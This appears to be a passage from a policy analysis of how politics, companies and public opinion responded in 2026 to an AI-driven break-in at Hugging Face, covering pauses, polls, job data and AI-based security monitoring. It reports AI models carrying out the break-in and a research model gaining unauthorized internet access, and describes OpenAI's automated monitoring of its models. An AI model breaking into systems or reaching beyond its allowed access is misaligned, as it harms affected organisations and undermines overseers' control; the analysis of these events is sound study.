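The break-in is less closely linked to the employees' letter. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the letter (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They worried mainly about how fast AI might improve AI, not about break-ins. OpenAI endorsed the letter but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The break-in probably drew more attention to the letter, but the signers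 could have made the same request if it hadn't happened.

The senators' bill also had a different origin. According to people who knew about the negotiations, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune acted largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. The senators saw the bill as the only realistic chance of a federal safety law before the November elections. Kingdon might have counted the resignation as a symbolic focusing event, but Birkland's narrower definition excludes it.

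### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's own decisions changed its behaviour more than any law did. It stopped some research uses of its models immediately after the break-in, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the finding about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause and for keeping its largest planned training run on hold. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

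The threshold in Astra's case resembles those that hunger monitors use to declare famine. A famine declaration has no set consequence, but OpenAI's safety policy had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. However, OpenAI sets the threshold, measures whether a model has crossed it and can change the rule. It is now rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and in February Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause. In August both companies were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

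The August measures did not prevent another incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The White House and the elections

Federal policy had begun to change before July. The Trump administration came into office opposed to most AI regulation. Kahn and Forlini date the shift to April, when Anthropic presented Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In June the president invited companies to let the government test their models before release. That month the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for about two weeks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not bring regulation by itself but was one of several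 alarms within a few months. The tanker accidents of 1989 and 1990 had a similar cumulative effect.

By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. The accord of September 29 was voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and followed many other warnings, so its timing reveals little about how much the break-in contributed.

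The elections are even weaker evidence. AI was a newly prominent issue, but according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### Opinion before and after July

Americans were worried about AI before the break-in. In mid-May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News (2026) that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

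The best way to check whether opinion moved afterwards is to compare answers to an identical question from the same pollster. Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. Support for more regulation rose six points to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the rise could have come before July.

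Several pollsters have also asked whether AI is moving too fast. The earlier figures come from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026). The later figure comes from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

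| Poll | Month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These polls used different wording and samples, and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Without those answers, its figure for "too fast" would be 75%. The September result is therefore no higher than two of the three earlier ones, and the table shows no sign of a jump after July.

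Other polls suggest that some kinds of worry are growing. YouGov's September survey was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% this year, while among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A rise over three years can't be attributed to one event in July. A partisan split over the danger could also produce the kind of deadlock that follows school shootings. So far the split is narrower on remedies, and 61% of Republicans told Navigator Research they wanted more regulation.

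Worry does not necessarily make AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters just before the summer, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all those polled named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, Navigator Research found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, though it still came behind inflation and the economy. The break-in has not yet produced a shift in opinion comparable to the one over AIDS, but that shift also took longer than two or three months.

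### Whether attention spread to slower harms

The responses to the break-in mostly deal with sudden dangers. The accord sets deadlines for safety teams, auditors and internal controls. OpenAI's new rules cover how it trains, monitors and isolates its models, and the House bill covers shutdowns and incident reports. None of these measures limits how much work or decision-making people hand over to AI. Slowing development, as the employees' letter proposes, could give people more time to notice how much they are handing over, but it would not stop them.

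People were already worried about AI's slower harms, and those worries did not need a runaway AI system to bring them into politics. A week before OpenAI's announcement, more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on the social and economic disruption that AI could bring, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

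Focus groups run by Engagious, a company that tests political messages, suggest that hearing about the break-in might persuade people. In July and August, conservative and liberal participants used dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, but conservatives did not find the warnings convincing. The second described the break-in instead, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a sizable effect. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

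The groups tested campaign messages, so they are poor evidence of what worries people most. The scripts supplied the list of current problems, which included jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. Still, the reactions to one message are directly relevant to gradual disempowerment. The claim that "AI is making people dumber" worked poorly because people who used AI did not think it was happening to them, although many worried about AI's effect on children. People may find it easier to see dependence on AI in others than in themselves.

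### Call centres

Call centres are an early place to look for a slow change in work, because chatbots answer routine questions well. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). That is a fall of about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of those who leave for other jobs find similar service, sales or office work, usually at lower pay.

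It is not certain that AI caused the fall. It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but companies were also moving customers to ordinary websites and apps. In the Philippines, a major hub for the industry, call centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has an interest in presenting the industry as healthy, and its figure includes other outsourced office work. Companies might also have moved jobs there from richer countries, which could explain growth in the Philippines but not a fall in the worldwide total.

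Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would show only that people were losing work, not who was making the decisions.

### Using AI to guard against AI

Computer security is a clearer example of people handing over judgement, and they have handed over more in response to the break-in. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models and investigate anything suspicious. When these systems raise a high-priority alert, employees are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company expects AI models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Hugging Face had itself used an AI model to fend off the attack.

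There are good reasons for this. The models took tens of thousands of actions during the break-in, far more than a person could follow in real time. OpenAI's employees can still shut a system down, but they will increasingly depend on other AI systems to tell them when. An event that alarmed people about losing control of AI has therefore led to more reliance on it, a mild version of the pattern *Policy myopia* describes. The new arrangements may well be safer, but they also make it harder for people to check the work themselves.

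### Preparing for a larger event

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

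The planning mainly involves educating members of Congress. In October the executives thought regulation had no chance of passing then, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. This would remove part of the advantage Birkland saw in suddenness. The date of an attack would still be a surprise, but the companies would have their arguments and preferred laws ready. Their critics would also be prepared, since they already have a kill-switch bill and a tested script.

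A revolt of this kind would partly confirm Jedlička's prediction of conflict over AI, although Jedlička expected that conflict to grow out of the loss of work and independence. A cyberattack would make people angry about a different problem. The first laws after it would probably concern security and shutdowns, because such laws have already been proposed. People worried about jobs or the spread of automated decisions would have to persuade Congress that the attack was a reason to act on those problems too.
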